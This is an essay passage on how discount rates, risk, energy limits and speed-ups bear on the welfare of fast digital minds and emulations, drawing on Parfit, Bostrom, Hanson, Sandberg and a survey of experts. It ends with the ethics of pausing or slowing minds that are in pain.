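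Survey evidence on whether people discount future lives is mixed. Lloyd discusses a study by Shane Frederick in which 64% of respondents called a death from pollution in 100 years and a death next year equally bad. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year.

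Lloyd explains this using the region of space and time that a person can still affect. The woman in the bunker can affect almost all the same events as someone living in the first town five days later. By the time the second missile launches, 70 years of those events are over, so nobody in the second town can affect them. Lloyd thinks this overlap between what two people can affect is a moral tie, somewhat like friendship or shared nationality, although he can't yet define its size exactly.

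On this account, the relevant time is clock time. If the woman were an emulation at *k* = 1,000, the first missile would be almost 14 subjective years away and the second 70,000, but the speed of light would set the same limit on what she could affect. Lloyd's theory concerns what people owe one another, not how good an outcome is, and his argument from overlap covers only those who have moral duties themselves, so the theory gives no clear reason to discount A's total.

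Lloyd adds that the weight of future people must level off somewhere above zero. At a constant 1% per clock year, saving one person now would matter more than saving a billion people about 2,070 years from now, which he considers extremely implausible. With a rate per subjective year, the same thing would happen to minds at *k* = 1,000 in just over two calendar years. Suppose instead that the weight falls from 1 towards a floor of 0.1:

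weight = 0.1 + 0.9 e^(−*δt*).

With subjective discounting at 1%, A is then worth 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 1,090 instead of 100. Its value is no longer capped at 1/*δ*, because every extra subjective year adds at least 0.1 units.

Mogensen bases his defence on kinship. Parents may care more about their children than about strangers, and somewhat less about grandchildren than about children, so concern may fade down the generations. The discount therefore depends on distance in the family tree, which time tracks only roughly. He also thinks the discount should be limited. Discounting at 1.5% a year for 500 years would mean valuing a benefit to one of us above the same benefit to each of 1,710 descendants. Since we shouldn't care less about descendants than about living strangers, we would also have to treat one of us as worth 1,710 strangers, which strikes him as excessive clan loyalty.

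Kinship gives an individual no reason to discount strangers, whenever they live, so it seems unable to justify a single discount rate for everyone. Mogensen replies with a case in which two mothers' children are drowning alongside a stranger, and the mothers can together save two of the three. Neither mother has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save both children. He argues that everyone alive now may likewise together have most reason to care about the next generation.

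If concern fades with kinship, the discount depends on the number of generations rather than on clock time or subjective time. If emulations produced a new generation every 30 subjective years at *k* = 1,000, a generation would take 11 calendar days, and concern could fade through 33 generations in a calendar year. But A's single mind has no descendants during its 10,000 subjective years, so kinship gives no reason to discount any of those years. Mogensen uses "kinship" for whatever ties, biological or not, give families reasons for partiality. It is an open question whether an emulation of someone's daughter would count as the daughter, a descendant or a stranger.

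### Caring less about one's own distant future

The best case for discounting by subjective time comes from Parfit's work on personal identity. He argued that a person's special concern for her future rests partly on psychological connections, such as lasting memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. These connections weaken over long periods. Parfit concluded, in a passage Ahmed quotes, that "I can rationally care less about my further future."

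Connections weaken as a mind lives, learns and forgets, so for an emulation they should follow subjective time. At *k* = 1,000, A's mind has 1,000 subjective years to change in one calendar year, and by the end it may have little in common with the mind that started. A woman in a freezer loses no connections, because no subjective time passes for her. The match isn't perfect, since engineers could give a digital mind a memory that never fades, and that mind would have less reason to discount its future.

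Ahmed objects that this kind of discounting makes people exploitable. He starts from the rule that a delay of a given length should reduce a benefit's value by the same proportion whenever the delay begins. Constant discount rates satisfy this rule. To show what can go wrong when the rule is broken, he imagines Alice, for whom a one-day delay leaves 80% of a benefit's value if the delay begins two days from now, but only 20% if it begins tomorrow.

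On Monday, Alice expects 60 units of welfare on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. Someone offers her 30 more units on Thursday in return for 20 of Wednesday's. On Monday, she values 30 units on Thursday as much as 24 on Wednesday, so she accepts and now expects 40 on Wednesday and 90 on Thursday. On Tuesday, someone offers her ten more units on Wednesday in return for 40 of Thursday's. She now values 40 units on Thursday only as much as eight on Wednesday, so she accepts again. She ends up with 50 units on each day, ten fewer per day than she originally expected.

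Psychological connections produce this pattern because they fade at different rates. Ahmed gives the deliberately extreme example of someone who loses half of her remaining memories and a fifth of her remaining character traits each day. If the two matter equally, her connection to herself after *T* days is

0.5 × 0.5*ᵀ* + 0.5 × 0.8*ᵀ*.

A one-day delay that begins tomorrow leaves 68% of a benefit's value, and one that begins the day after tomorrow leaves 72%. The percentage rises because memories are lost first, so more of the remaining connections are durable. Ahmed proves that it also rises with any mixture of different constant rates.

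Alice could avoid the trap by becoming more patient with age at exactly the right pace, but Ahmed sees no reason why having lived longer should make her care more about her future. Ahmed also remarks that it would be a serious limitation if Parfit's argument supported efficient discounting only for beings whose connections all fade at the same rate. Humans are probably not like that, but engineers might be able to build a digital mind that is. For such a mind, a constant discount rate per subjective year would fit Parfit's reason and avoid the trap.

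### Why a planner has no subjective date

Even if Parfit is right about how a person may treat her own future, a government deciding for many minds can't simply do the same, because those minds share no subjective date. Ten calendar years from now, A's mind will have lived another 10,000 subjective years, C's human another ten, and someone in a freezer none.

The government might discount each mind's welfare by that mind's own subjective time. Suppose a human and 21,000 minds at *k* = 1,000 are each due to have a subjective day of pain one calendar year from now. At 1% per subjective year, the human's pain has a weight of 0.99 today and each fast mind's has a weight of about 1/22,000, so the government would rather spare the human than all the fast minds. When the day arrives, every pain has a weight of 1, and the government wishes it had chosen the fast minds, even though it has learned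 nothing new.

Discounting by subjective time would also make the value of what happens to a mind later depend on how fast it runs until then. Suppose an emulation will be tortured for a subjective year, starting ten calendar years from now. If it runs at human speed until then, the torture starts with 90% of its full weight. If it runs at *k* = 1,000, the weight is practically zero. The government could therefore make the torture seem unimportant by speeding the emulation up beforehand, although the torture would be just as bad. Today's emulation might care little about its distant future self because that self is almost a stranger to it, but a government can't give that reason, since it is supposed to care about strangers.

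Another problem arises if the government starts each new mind's clock at its creation. It could then raise the decade's value from 100 to 9,950 by replacing A's mind with a new one after every subjective year, because each new mind's year would be worth 0.995. The outcome with these 9,999 replacements would count as nearly 100 times better, even though no year would contain more welfare.

Averaging the rates doesn't help. With equal weight on a human and a fast mind, the average discount factor after *t* clock years is

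0.5 e^(−0.01*t*) + 0.5 e^(−10*t*).

Delaying a benefit by one year from now halves its value, but delaying it by another year after that reduces its value by only 1%. Ahmed proves that this kind of mixture is inconsistent, and the government could lose out in the same way as Alice if it applied the mixture afresh every year.

A planner who insists on pure time preference should therefore use clock time, which is the same for everyone on Earth and doesn't change when a mind speeds up. The planner would still have to answer Cowen's objection about the astronauts. Setting *δ* to zero avoids both problems.

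### Risk

People who reject pure time preference usually still discount for risk, since future welfare is worth less if it might never happen. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends discount rates on this basis, as a way to account for outcomes that a model leaves out. The right clock for this kind of discounting depends on what causes the risk.

Asteroids, earthquakes and wars between human governments occur at rates set by clock time. At a hazard rate of 0.1% per clock year, expected survival is 1/0.001 = 1,000 clock years, which is a million subjective years for a mind at *k* = 1,000. Fast minds are therefore much safer from such events per subjective year, because they experience more time before a disaster occurs. The freezer gives no such protection, and over 1,000 clock years at this rate the woman in it has only a 37% chance of surviving until her revival.

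Other risks may come from the minds themselves. If they invent dangerous technologies, quarrel or make fatal mistakes at the same rate per subjective year as humans, the danger per clock year rises with *k*. Let *a* be the hazard per clock year from outside, and *b* the hazard per subjective year from the minds' own activity. The total hazard per clock year is *a* + *bk*, and expected survival in subjective years is

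*k* / (*a* + *bk*).

With *a* = 0.1%, even a small *b* makes a large difference at high speeds.

| *k* | Expected subjective years, *b* = 0 | Expected subjective years, *b* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 909 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,901 |
| 10⁶ | 1,000,000,000 | just under 10,000 |

In the right-hand column, raising *k* from 1,000 to a million adds less than 1% to these minds' subjective life expectancy, because they would destroy themselves after about 10,000 subjective years at either speed.

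Risk that minds create through their own mistakes does not always favour slow minds. With a hazard of 0.1% per clock year, A has an expected value of 9,950. With a hazard of 0.1% per subjective year, its expected value is 1,000. If each of B's minds endangers only itself, the danger to each depends on its own speed, and B is worth 9,950 in both cases. If any mind's mistake could destroy all of them, the danger depends on how much thinking they do in total per clock year. B's 1,000 minds together do as much as A's one, so they make as many fatal mistakes, and B is also worth 1,000.

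Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, warn against putting every risk into the discount rate. The rate should include only background risk, meaning risk that is the same whatever we choose. If a decision itself makes extinction more likely, we should count against it all the welfare that extinction would prevent. A government considering raising *k* from 1 to 1,000, and expecting this to make disaster more likely, should therefore compare the expected totals at both speeds. If it uses one hazard rate for both, it leaves out what may be the main harm of speeding up.

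Parfit wanted to keep even background risk out of the discount rate and include it directly in the expected value of each outcome. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the two methods can give the same result, and they do when the hazard is constant. But a data centre that is certain to close in exactly ten years has a hazard of zero until then, and no constant rate describes it well. For most particular cases it is easier and safer to write down the chance that the minds are still running at each date.

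### Expected lifetimes and planning horizons

An agent's natural discount rate arguably depends less on how fast it thinks than on how long it expects to live, or at least to keep getting what it values, and how far ahead it can plan before its predictions are no better than guesses. Neither has to shrink as *k* rises, so a mind that can do a century of thinking in a day may not care as little about tomorrow as humans care about the next century.

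How far ahead a fast mind can plan depends on the speed of what it is trying to predict. Suppose a mind at *k* = 1,000 can make useful predictions about human politics for about five calendar years. Taking the inverse of that horizon as a crude discount rate gives 20% per calendar year, or 0.02% per subjective year. In subjective time, the mind would be far more patient than any politician. If it lives among other fast minds and can predict their behaviour for only five subjective years, the same rule gives 20% per subjective year, and it can plan usefully for less than two calendar days.

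This argument plausibly describes how a sensible agent plans. It is much weaker as a theory of value, because an outcome that nobody can predict may still be very good or very bad for those who live through it. Someone who expects to die in five years can also care what happens in six. That leaves a point about uncertainty, which expected value already takes into account.

### Growth and interest

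The growth term, *ηg*, can be calculated on either clock as long as the units match. Suppose consumption per person doubles every calendar month. For minds at *k* = 1,000, it doubles every 83 subjective years, or grows about 0.8% per subjective year. If *η* is 1, an extra unit of consumption is worth half as much after each doubling, whichever clock is used. An economy that grew by 2% per calendar year would take 35,000 subjective years to double, so these minds would see almost no growth.

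For anyone who measures welfare in subjective time, *g* should be the growth of consumption per mind per subjective year. If each mind's income doubles but it also runs twice as fast, its consumption per subjective year stays the same, so extra goods are worth as much to it as before. The same is true if the economy doubles by running twice as many minds, each on the same income as before. Hanson's forecast that the em economy would double every few weeks is therefore not enough to calculate *g*.

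Some economists also use *η* to express concern for equality, raising it because they think richer generations should get less help. Beard and Kaczmarek object that *η* describes how much welfare people get from consumption, which is a matter of fact, and would put the concern for equality into *δ* instead. On their approach, the reason to discount is that later people will be better off, so A's mind would get no discount for living a long time at the same level of welfare.

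Interest, unlike growth, is already tied to a particular clock. Krugman (2010), in a tongue-in-cheek paper based on a 1978 manuscript, asked how to calculate the cost of capital tied up in goods on a spacecraft when the length of the voyage depends on who measures it. Wei (2013), in *Economics of interstellar trade*, answers that interest accrues according to the planets' clocks, because a trader who didn't send the goods could have bought a bond at home that pays by the planet's calendar.

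The same reasoning applies to a digital mind with a bank account. At 5% interest per clock year, a human who wants to spend one unit a year forever needs savings of 20 units. A mind at *k* = 1,000 that wants to spend one unit per subjective year needs 20,000 units, because the account earns only 0.005% per subjective year.

If minds discount by subjective time, fast ones should borrow from slow ones. A mind at *k* = 1,000 with a *δ* of 1% per subjective year would accept interest of up to 1,000% per calendar year, if it cared only about when it got its welfare. Humans could live off the interest while faster minds did most of the work. Direct loans might be impractical, though, because a human lender's week-long holiday would last 19 subjective years for the borrower, and a one-day wait for approval would last almost three. Lenders at intermediate speeds might have to pass the money along.

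### Which clock for which part

| Part of the discount rate | Clock | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, for a planner | None if *δ* is zero, otherwise clock time | Minds share no subjective date, and changing their speeds would change the values |
| Lloyd's duty to save | Clock time | The events a person can still affect depend on the speed of light, not the speed of thought |
| Kinship | Generations | Concern fades with distance in the family tree |
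| Concern for one's own future | Roughly subjective time | Memories and traits change as a mind lives, and stay the same while it is frozen |
| Outside risk | Clock time | Asteroids and earthquakes don't speed up with the minds |
| Risk from the minds' own activity | Subjective time, added over minds if the danger is shared | More thinking and acting gives more chances for a fatal mistake |
| Planning horizon | The clock of whatever the mind is predicting | Human affairs change slowly for a fast mind, while other fast minds don't |
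| Growth | Either, with matching units | A doubling is the same event on both clocks |
| Interest | Clock time | The alternative investment pays by the calendar |

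## How speed changes the value of the near and the distant future

How much running faster adds to a digital mind's future depends mostly on what ends that future. If the mind has to stop on a certain date, running faster lets it experience more before then. If it stops when its energy runs out, running faster brings the end closer and may reduce how much it experiences in total.

### Whether time or energy runs out first

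Suppose that *n* minds run at speed *k* until a fixed date *T* clock years away, and have all the energy they want. Each lives through *kT* subjective years, so

total subjective time = *n* × *k* × *T*.

When a mind's future is limited by clock time, doubling its speed doubles the total subjective time it will have. This applies to Case A if its data centre has to close after ten years.

Now suppose there is no closing date, but the minds have a fixed store of energy, *E*, and each subjective second of one mind's life uses an amount *ε*. Together they use *nkε* per clock second, so the store lasts *E*/(*nkε*) clock seconds. In each of those they get *nk* subjective seconds, which makes

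total subjective time = *nk* × *E*/(*nkε*) = *E*/*ε*.

Both *n* and *k* cancel, so in this energy-limited future, faster minds have the same total amount of experience, but sooner. If *ε* rises with speed, as it does on very fast hardware, they have less experience in total.

The next table is only an illustration. It is based on one mind whose hardware uses 20 watts at human speed, as the brain does, so *ε* is 20 joules. The energy store holds 1.75 gigawatt-hours, enough for 10,000 subjective years at that rate. In the last column, *ε* starts at 20 joules and rises by 20 joules for every 1,000 added to *k*.

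| *k* | Subjective years before a ten-year deadline, with unlimited energy | Subjective years from the store, constant *ε* | Subjective years from the store, rising *ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 9,990 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 10⁶ | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

For people who measure welfare in clock time, running a happy mind faster adds no welfare before a deadline and reduces total welfare when energy is limited. With constant *ε*, the energy store can run a happy mind for 10,000 clock years at *k* = 1, but for only ten at *k* = 1,000.

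When a future has both limits, the total is the smaller of *nkT* and *E*/*ε*. These are equal when *k* = *E*/(*nεT*), which is 1,000 for one mind with this energy store, constant *ε* and a ten-year deadline. A slower mind still has energy left at the deadline, and a faster one runs out before then.

Minds powered by a star have a steady supply of energy rather than a store. If they receive energy *P* per clock second and each subjective second uses *ε*, together they can experience *P*/*ε* subjective seconds per clock second, or *PT*/*ε* over a period *T*. A few fast minds can use the whole supply just as many slow ones can, so speed matters only if some of the energy would otherwise go to waste.

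### The cost of delay

Nearly all the power of the stars now goes to waste. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives it could support. Bostrom assumed 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and a planet-sized computer running on each star's energy at 10⁴² operations per second. If a human brain needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, these computers could run 10³⁸ minds at human speed. At one life per century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster then means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer per second. Even with no digital minds and ten billion biological humans around each star, each second of delay means more than 10¹³ fewer lives.

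Speed doesn't change the larger figure, because Bostrom starts from a supply of computing power. Dividing that power among fewer, faster minds lowers their total lifetime in clock years but leaves their total subjective time the same, as with the hardware for A and B.

The figures seem to call for the fastest possible technological progress, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. The stars will last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause or prevent is a matter of years or decades. Suppose the usable future lasts *L* years and produces value at a steady rate. A delay of *d* years loses a fraction *d*/*L* of that value, whereas raising the chance of reaching the future by Δ*p* increases its expected value by at least a fraction Δ*p*. A safer course is therefore worth any delay up to

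*d* = Δ*p* × *L*.

If *L* is a billion years, reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of potential) by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay, which matches Bostrom's figure. He concludes that for utilitarians who want the largest total of welfare, reducing this risk matters far more than avoiding delay.

The speed-up factor doesn't appear in this formula. If running faster multiplies the subjective time in the future by 1,000, it also multiplies the subjective time lost to a delay by 1,000, so the comparison stays the same. The length of the future in clock years matters a great deal. If all digital minds had to stop two clock years from now, one percentage point would be worth only a week of delay. A planner with a pure time preference of 1% per clock year should accept about one year of delay for the same percentage point, even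 if the stars last for billions of years.

Bostrom's ranking also changes on a person-affecting view, which gives little or no weight to creating new people. If nobody alive today will live to see the supercluster settled, extinction is bad mainly because it cuts short existing lives, by about 40 years each on average. That would be a terrible disaster, but Bostrom puts it in the same range as poverty and disease. But he thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that some people alive today will survive that long. With advanced technology, they could live for perhaps billions of subjective years. A 1% chance of a billion subjective years is worth ten million years in expectation, if later years are as good as earlier ones.

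People who hold this view have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives, so they have a reason to hurry. They also have a reason to value mental speed, because fast minds could live a billion subjective years in less calendar time, with less exposure to outside disasters.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Bostrom counts energy that nobody uses now as lost. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argue that an advanced civilisation should leave most of its energy unused for an extremely long time. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer, and suggest it as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens.

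Their argument starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

energy per bit = 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules × temperature in kelvins.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat. Reversible computers avoid most erasures, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors. Space is now at about three kelvins because of radiation left over from the Big Bang. As the universe expands, this will fall to a final temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins in roughly 1.4 trillion years. A joule will then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it is today. On these figures, the mass of the Earth alone could power more computation in that era than the whole observable universe could power now.

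In the formula for energy-limited futures, waiting reduces *ε* and so increases *E*/*ε*. The full factor of 10³⁰ may be unachievable. Sandberg and colleagues think that below about 10⁻⁸ kelvins, further cooling would no longer make errors from quantum effects rarer, so a civilisation might sensibly start computing after some 270 billion years. Its energy would then support about 300 million times as much computation as it does now.

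Running slowly also helps when a civilisation's temperature is determined by its waste heat, because that temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it uses. If it cuts its power by a factor of 10,000, it becomes ten times colder, and each joule can do ten times as much computation. Its minds then run at a thousandth of their former speed, but the energy lasts 10,000 times as long, so they get ten times as much subjective time in total. They wouldn't notice the change if they lived in a virtual world that slowed down with them.

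A civilisation the size of a supercluster could stay below 3 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvins while using a single watt, and still perform 3.8 × 10³³ erasures per second. A signal would take 326 million years to cross it, which would be a serious obstacle for one mind spread across the whole region but would hardly matter if the civilisation wanted many separate happy minds, as in case B.

If this is right, delay loses much less value than Bostrom's figures imply. According to Sandberg and colleagues, a typical star turns less than 0.1% of its mass into light over its lifetime, so a civilisation able to convert matter into energy would waste very little by letting the stars burn for now. It would lose more as the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Since the future would be worth far more and less would be lost by waiting, Sandberg and colleagues say the case for reducing early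 risks is even stronger.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a civilisation doesn't need to release its waste heat into empty space, because the universe is full of things at different temperatures. A heat engine running between a hot object and a cold one can supply the work for erasing bits, and the cold object can absorb the disorder that leaves the computer's memory, until both objects reach the same temperature. The number of bits the pair can erase depends on how far it starts from that equilibrium, a quantity physicists call negentropy, and not on the temperature of space. A civilisation therefore loses nothing by using the pair today.

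Waiting helps only once the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought all of it to a single temperature. The only temperature difference left to exploit is then between this matter and the background radiation, and it grows as the background cools. If the civilisation exploits each small drop in temperature as it happens, halving the size of the drops doubles their number but quarters the yield from each, so the total yield approaches zero as the drops get smaller. If it waits until the end, the yield is inversely proportional to the final temperature. Bennett and colleagues suggest that even at that stage, it could build a large container to trap some of the background radiation and use that as a new cold object.

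They also argue that error correction is not the only cost. Driving a computation forward produces a kind of friction, which costs more per operation the less time each operation takes. If errors occur at a constant rate per clock second, correcting them costs more per operation the longer each operation takes. For operations lasting a time *τ*, the cost of each is

*f*/*τ* + *gτ*,

where *f* stands for friction and *g* for errors. The cost is lowest at *τ* = √(*f*/*g*). An energy-limited civilisation therefore has a best speed, and it wastes energy by running much slower as well as by running much faster.

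The reply is convincing for the universe as it is now, which is far from having a single temperature. Bennett and colleagues admit that their model leaves out much of real cosmology, so it is less clear whether waiting would help in the extremely distant future. But if they are right about the present, running minds today doesn't use up energy that would be worth 10³⁰ times as much later, and an energy-limited civilisation would get about the same total of subjective years whether it had them early or late.

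### A short era with many subjective years

At the other extreme, Hanson guesses that the age of emulations will last only a year or two by the calendar, extrapolating from the ages of foragers, farmers and industry. *A Post-Em-Era Hint* adds that typical emulations may experience millennia in that time. At *k* = 1,000, two calendar years are 2,000 subjective years.

Suppose a billion ems run at *k* = 1,000 for two years. Together they live through two trillion subjective years, as much as eight billion humans do in 250 years. Measured in clock time, they live only two billion years, as much as eight billion humans do in three months. A government that spent those two years studying how to treat ems would have missed more subjective experience than humanity has had since the Industrial Revolution, though the delay would seem much less serious if measured by clock time.

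Most of the experience would come near the end of the two years. If the number of ems doubles every month while their speed stays the same, half of all the subjective time up to any date falls in the month before it. A rule protecting ems from mistreatment would then do most of its good near the end of the era, but might be easiest to introduce near the beginning, when there were few ems and little money at stake.

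Some critics expect the age of ems to end within hours because other kinds of AI would quickly overtake them. Hanson once estimated that the economy would double about ten times between the first ems and human-level AI of other kinds. If ems experienced a century or more during each doubling, even this short gap would contain a thousand subjective years. But he assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so human-level AI now looks more likely to come before ems, and the first fast digital minds may well be AI systems.

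The number of digital minds may grow quickly, because training a large AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. When a company first trains a system that has experiences, it will already own the hardware to run many copies. In *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, Saad calls this a compute overhang. His example is Grok 3, whose training run was the largest estimated at the time, at 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Joe Carlsmith, who has studied how much computation the brain does, put this at around 10,000 years' worth of human experience, the same number of subjective years as in cases A and B. The comparison concerns only amounts of computation and is not evidence that Grok 3 experienced anything.

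Saad also expects an overhang of abilities. AI systems may learn to pursue long-term goals, use tools and understand their own situation before any of them has experiences. The first system to have experiences could then have many interests from the start, instead of acquiring them slowly as a child does.

### What the experts expected

Caviola and Saad's survey is the most direct attempt to find out how fast the welfare of digital minds might grow. Its 67 respondents were 18 specialists in digital minds, 18 people in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and four people who claimed no particular expertise. For this part of the survey, they all had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning AI system created by 2040.

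The respondents then estimated how many years would pass before all digital minds together matched the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. Welfare capacity is how much good or harm can happen to a mind in ways that matter morally.

| Number of humans matched | Median answer, years after the first digital mind | Mean answer, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million | 2 | 33.2 |
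| 1 billion | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 497.6 |

The median respondent therefore expected digital minds to match a billion humans within five years and far exceed all of humanity within ten. The means are much higher because a minority expected growth to take centuries or longer. Medians describe the typical respondent better, but the gap between mean and median shows that these experts disagreed widely.

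One respondent calculated that going from a billion digital minds to a trillion would take less than three years. The calculation assumed that each mind needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a trillion need 10²⁷. The computing power used to train AI systems was growing 4.6-fold per year, and better algorithms were tripling what each operation could achieve, so effective computing power was growing nearly 14-fold per year. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the 4.6-fold figure describes training runs, and the world's total stock of chips could grow more slowly. Other respondents thought that energy, money, regulation or a lack of demand for such minds would limit growth.

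The medians are also conditional on a scenario that the respondents didn't think likely, since their median chance of any digital mind by 2040 was only 40%. One respondent pointed out that if people do create one that soon, digital minds are probably easy to create, so more should follow quickly. The forecast would be slower if the first one arrived late and with difficulty. The sample is also probably biased towards people who take digital minds seriously, which could affect the medians.

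The survey also does not show how much of the growth would come from speed. One respondent noted that a digital mind could have many more experiences than a human in the same clock time. Another objected that welfare might depend on clock time, in which case these extra experiences would add nothing. Most respondents doubted that minds with over 1,000 times human welfare capacity would contribute much to the total in the first ten years. A mind a little faster than the one in case A would reach that level on the subjective measure, so most respondents probably expected many minds rather than a few very fast ones.

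The answers were about digital minds' capacity for welfare, and a mind with a large capacity for welfare can also suffer a lot. Respondents were only slightly inclined to expect digital minds to have good lives overall, and some thought that neglect, mistreatment or painful training would make their lives bad. If those respondents are right, running faster makes the first years worse, in the same proportion as it would have made them better had the lives been good.

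If civilisation goes on to settle the stars, the first years will contain little of the total welfare, however good or bad they are. The two trillion subjective years in the illustration above would pass in less than a billionth of a billionth of a second in Bostrom's supercluster. Early welfare makes up much of what is at stake only if the future is short, settlement is almost impossible, or one discounts later welfare heavily. Otherwise the early years matter mainly because they influence what comes after. Hanson says in MIT IDE's interview that he doesn't know what would follow the age of ems, but that humans and retired ems would care about it greatly.

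### Whether fast minds would leave home

Cannell, whose higher estimate of *k* was a billion, doubted that fast minds would settle the stars at all. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes about 42 calendar years to reach the nearest star beyond the sun. That is 42,000 subjective years for a mind at *k* = 1,000, and 42 million at *k* = 10⁶. The resources spent on the trip could instead have gone into better computers at home. Cannell thought every increase in speed would make travel less attractive, so civilisations would grow smaller, denser and faster instead of spreading out. He offered this as another answer to the Fermi paradox. Hanson also expects speed to discourage space travel, since even a trip across a city seems very slow to an em at *k* = 1,000.

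Saad cites Toby Newberry's estimates of how many digital people the future could hold if they used 1% of the available starlight as efficiently as a human brain uses energy. The solar system could support 10³⁰ of them and the reachable universe 10⁵⁴. Staying in the solar system would therefore reduce the number of digital people by a factor of 10²⁴, which is far larger than any speed-up. Fast minds couldn't make up for this by living more quickly, because the estimates depend on the energy supply, which speed doesn't increase.

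One reply to Cannell is that nobody has to live through the journey. Someone bored by a bullet's flight across a room could switch off for a few milliseconds, and a crew could do the same for a 42-year trip. If the crew instead ran at 10⁻¹⁰ of human speed, Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest worthwhile em, the trip would take about an eighth of a subjective second. Those who stay behind needn't wait either, since they can launch an unattended ship and do other things.

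Cannell also assumes that fast minds are impatient, but patience may depend more on life expectancy than on speed. If a mind expects to survive for a million calendar years, a 42-year trip takes up the same tiny fraction of its life however fast it thinks.

His argument about what else the resources could be used for is stronger. In an economy that doubles every month, anything spent on a starship could have earned an enormous return at home. But such growth can't last the whole trip. In 42 years the economy would double 504 times and grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵², far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Long before the ship arrived, the minds at home would have run short of matter and energy, and other stars would be the obvious place to find more.

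The strongest objection is that even if only one group of fast minds in a million prefers to expand, that group will eventually control nearly all the resources outside the solar system. Sandberg and colleagues see the same difficulty for any theory on which aliens all choose to stay quiet, because a single exception would refute it. They suggest that a well-coordinated civilisation might enforce the choice on its members and younger neighbours. Cannell can't easily use this defence. He predicted that messages between very fast minds would take so long in subjective time that the minds would split into many separate cultures, and that strong central governments would be unlikely to survive.

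## Urgency, punishment and deliberation between fast and slow minds

Fast minds that stay near Earth will share laws, contracts and governments with people who think at human speed. Many of these shared rules will state a length of time, such as a prison term or a month's notice. For a mind at *k* = 1,000, a month by the clock is a thousand subjective months, so each such rule has to specify clock time or subjective time.

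### Whose pain to relieve first

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether it is more urgent to help a fast AI than a human when both are in pain. At *k* = 1,000, a ten-minute delay means about seven subjective days of pain for the fast mind. If the pains are equally intense, the delay harms the fast mind 1,000 times as much as the human when harm is measured in subjective time, and equally when it is measured in clock time.

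When one doctor has to treat both, the order also depends on how long each treatment takes. Suppose the human's takes *a* minutes and the fast mind's takes *b*. Treating the fast mind first makes the human wait *b* minutes, while treating the human first makes the fast mind wait *a* minutes, each with a weight of *w*(*k*). The fast mind should therefore go first if

*w*(*k*) × *a* > *b*.

Suppose the human needs a one-minute injection and the fast mind needs an eight-hour software repair. Treating the human first makes the fast mind wait one minute, which it experiences as 1,000 minutes. Treating the fast mind first makes the human wait 480 minutes. If we minimize subjective waiting time, the human should therefore spend eight hours in pain waiting for a one-minute treatment. If we minimize waiting by the clock, the human should go first.

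This calculation assumes that both pains continue until someone treats them, but many pains end by themselves. A migraine that would last eight hours in a human ends after 29 clock seconds in an emulation at *k* = 1,000. A doctor who arrives ten minutes after both migraines start can spare the human most of the pain, but the emulation's migraine has already ended. Even someone who counts subjective time should send the doctor to the human. A fast mind's pain is especially urgent only if it will last until someone intervenes.

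### Slowing or pausing a mind in pain

If engineers can change the emulation's speed within seconds, the doctor may not have to choose. The table shows how much pain the emulation feels during a ten-minute wait, assuming it has no experiences while paused.

| What the engineers do | Pain in subjective time | Pain in clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it at *k* = 1,000 | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| Slow it to *k* = 1 | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
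| Pause it | none | none |

Pausing works whether suffering is measured in subjective time or clock time, while slowing helps only if subjective time matters. Slowing can also make things worse. If the pain is a migraine that would have ended by itself, slowing the mind to human speed stretches it from 29 seconds to eight hours, which multiplies the suffering by 1,000 in clock time but adds none in subjective time.

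The harm or benefit of a pause depends on whether the mind can make up the time later. If the data centre in case A must close on a fixed date, a ten-minute pause takes away seven subjective days of life, or ten minutes if life is measured by clock time. Losing those days would benefit a mind in agony, but probably not one with a mild headache. If there is no closing date, the mind can have those days later.

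A paused mind also misses what happens to its friends. If it is paused for a month, it loses a month of its human friends' company, but friends running at *k* = 1,000 live through 82 subjective years in that time and may be strangers to it when it resumes.

A pause is much less bad than death if someone restarts the mind. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg explains that death is usually bad partly because it irreversibly ends a person's experience and identity. But a mind that nobody ever restarts is no better off than a dead one. Sandberg worries about damaged emulations that need a lot of resources and can't realistically be cured, but that people would have no more right to switch off than a human patient. Storing them would take fewer resources than running them, and would keep open the chance of a cure.

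BioEdge, discussing Sandberg's work, asks whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time. Such a right should specify subjective time, because one clock hour per year would give a mind at *k* = 1,000 about six weeks of experience and a mind at a thousandth of human speed less than four seconds.

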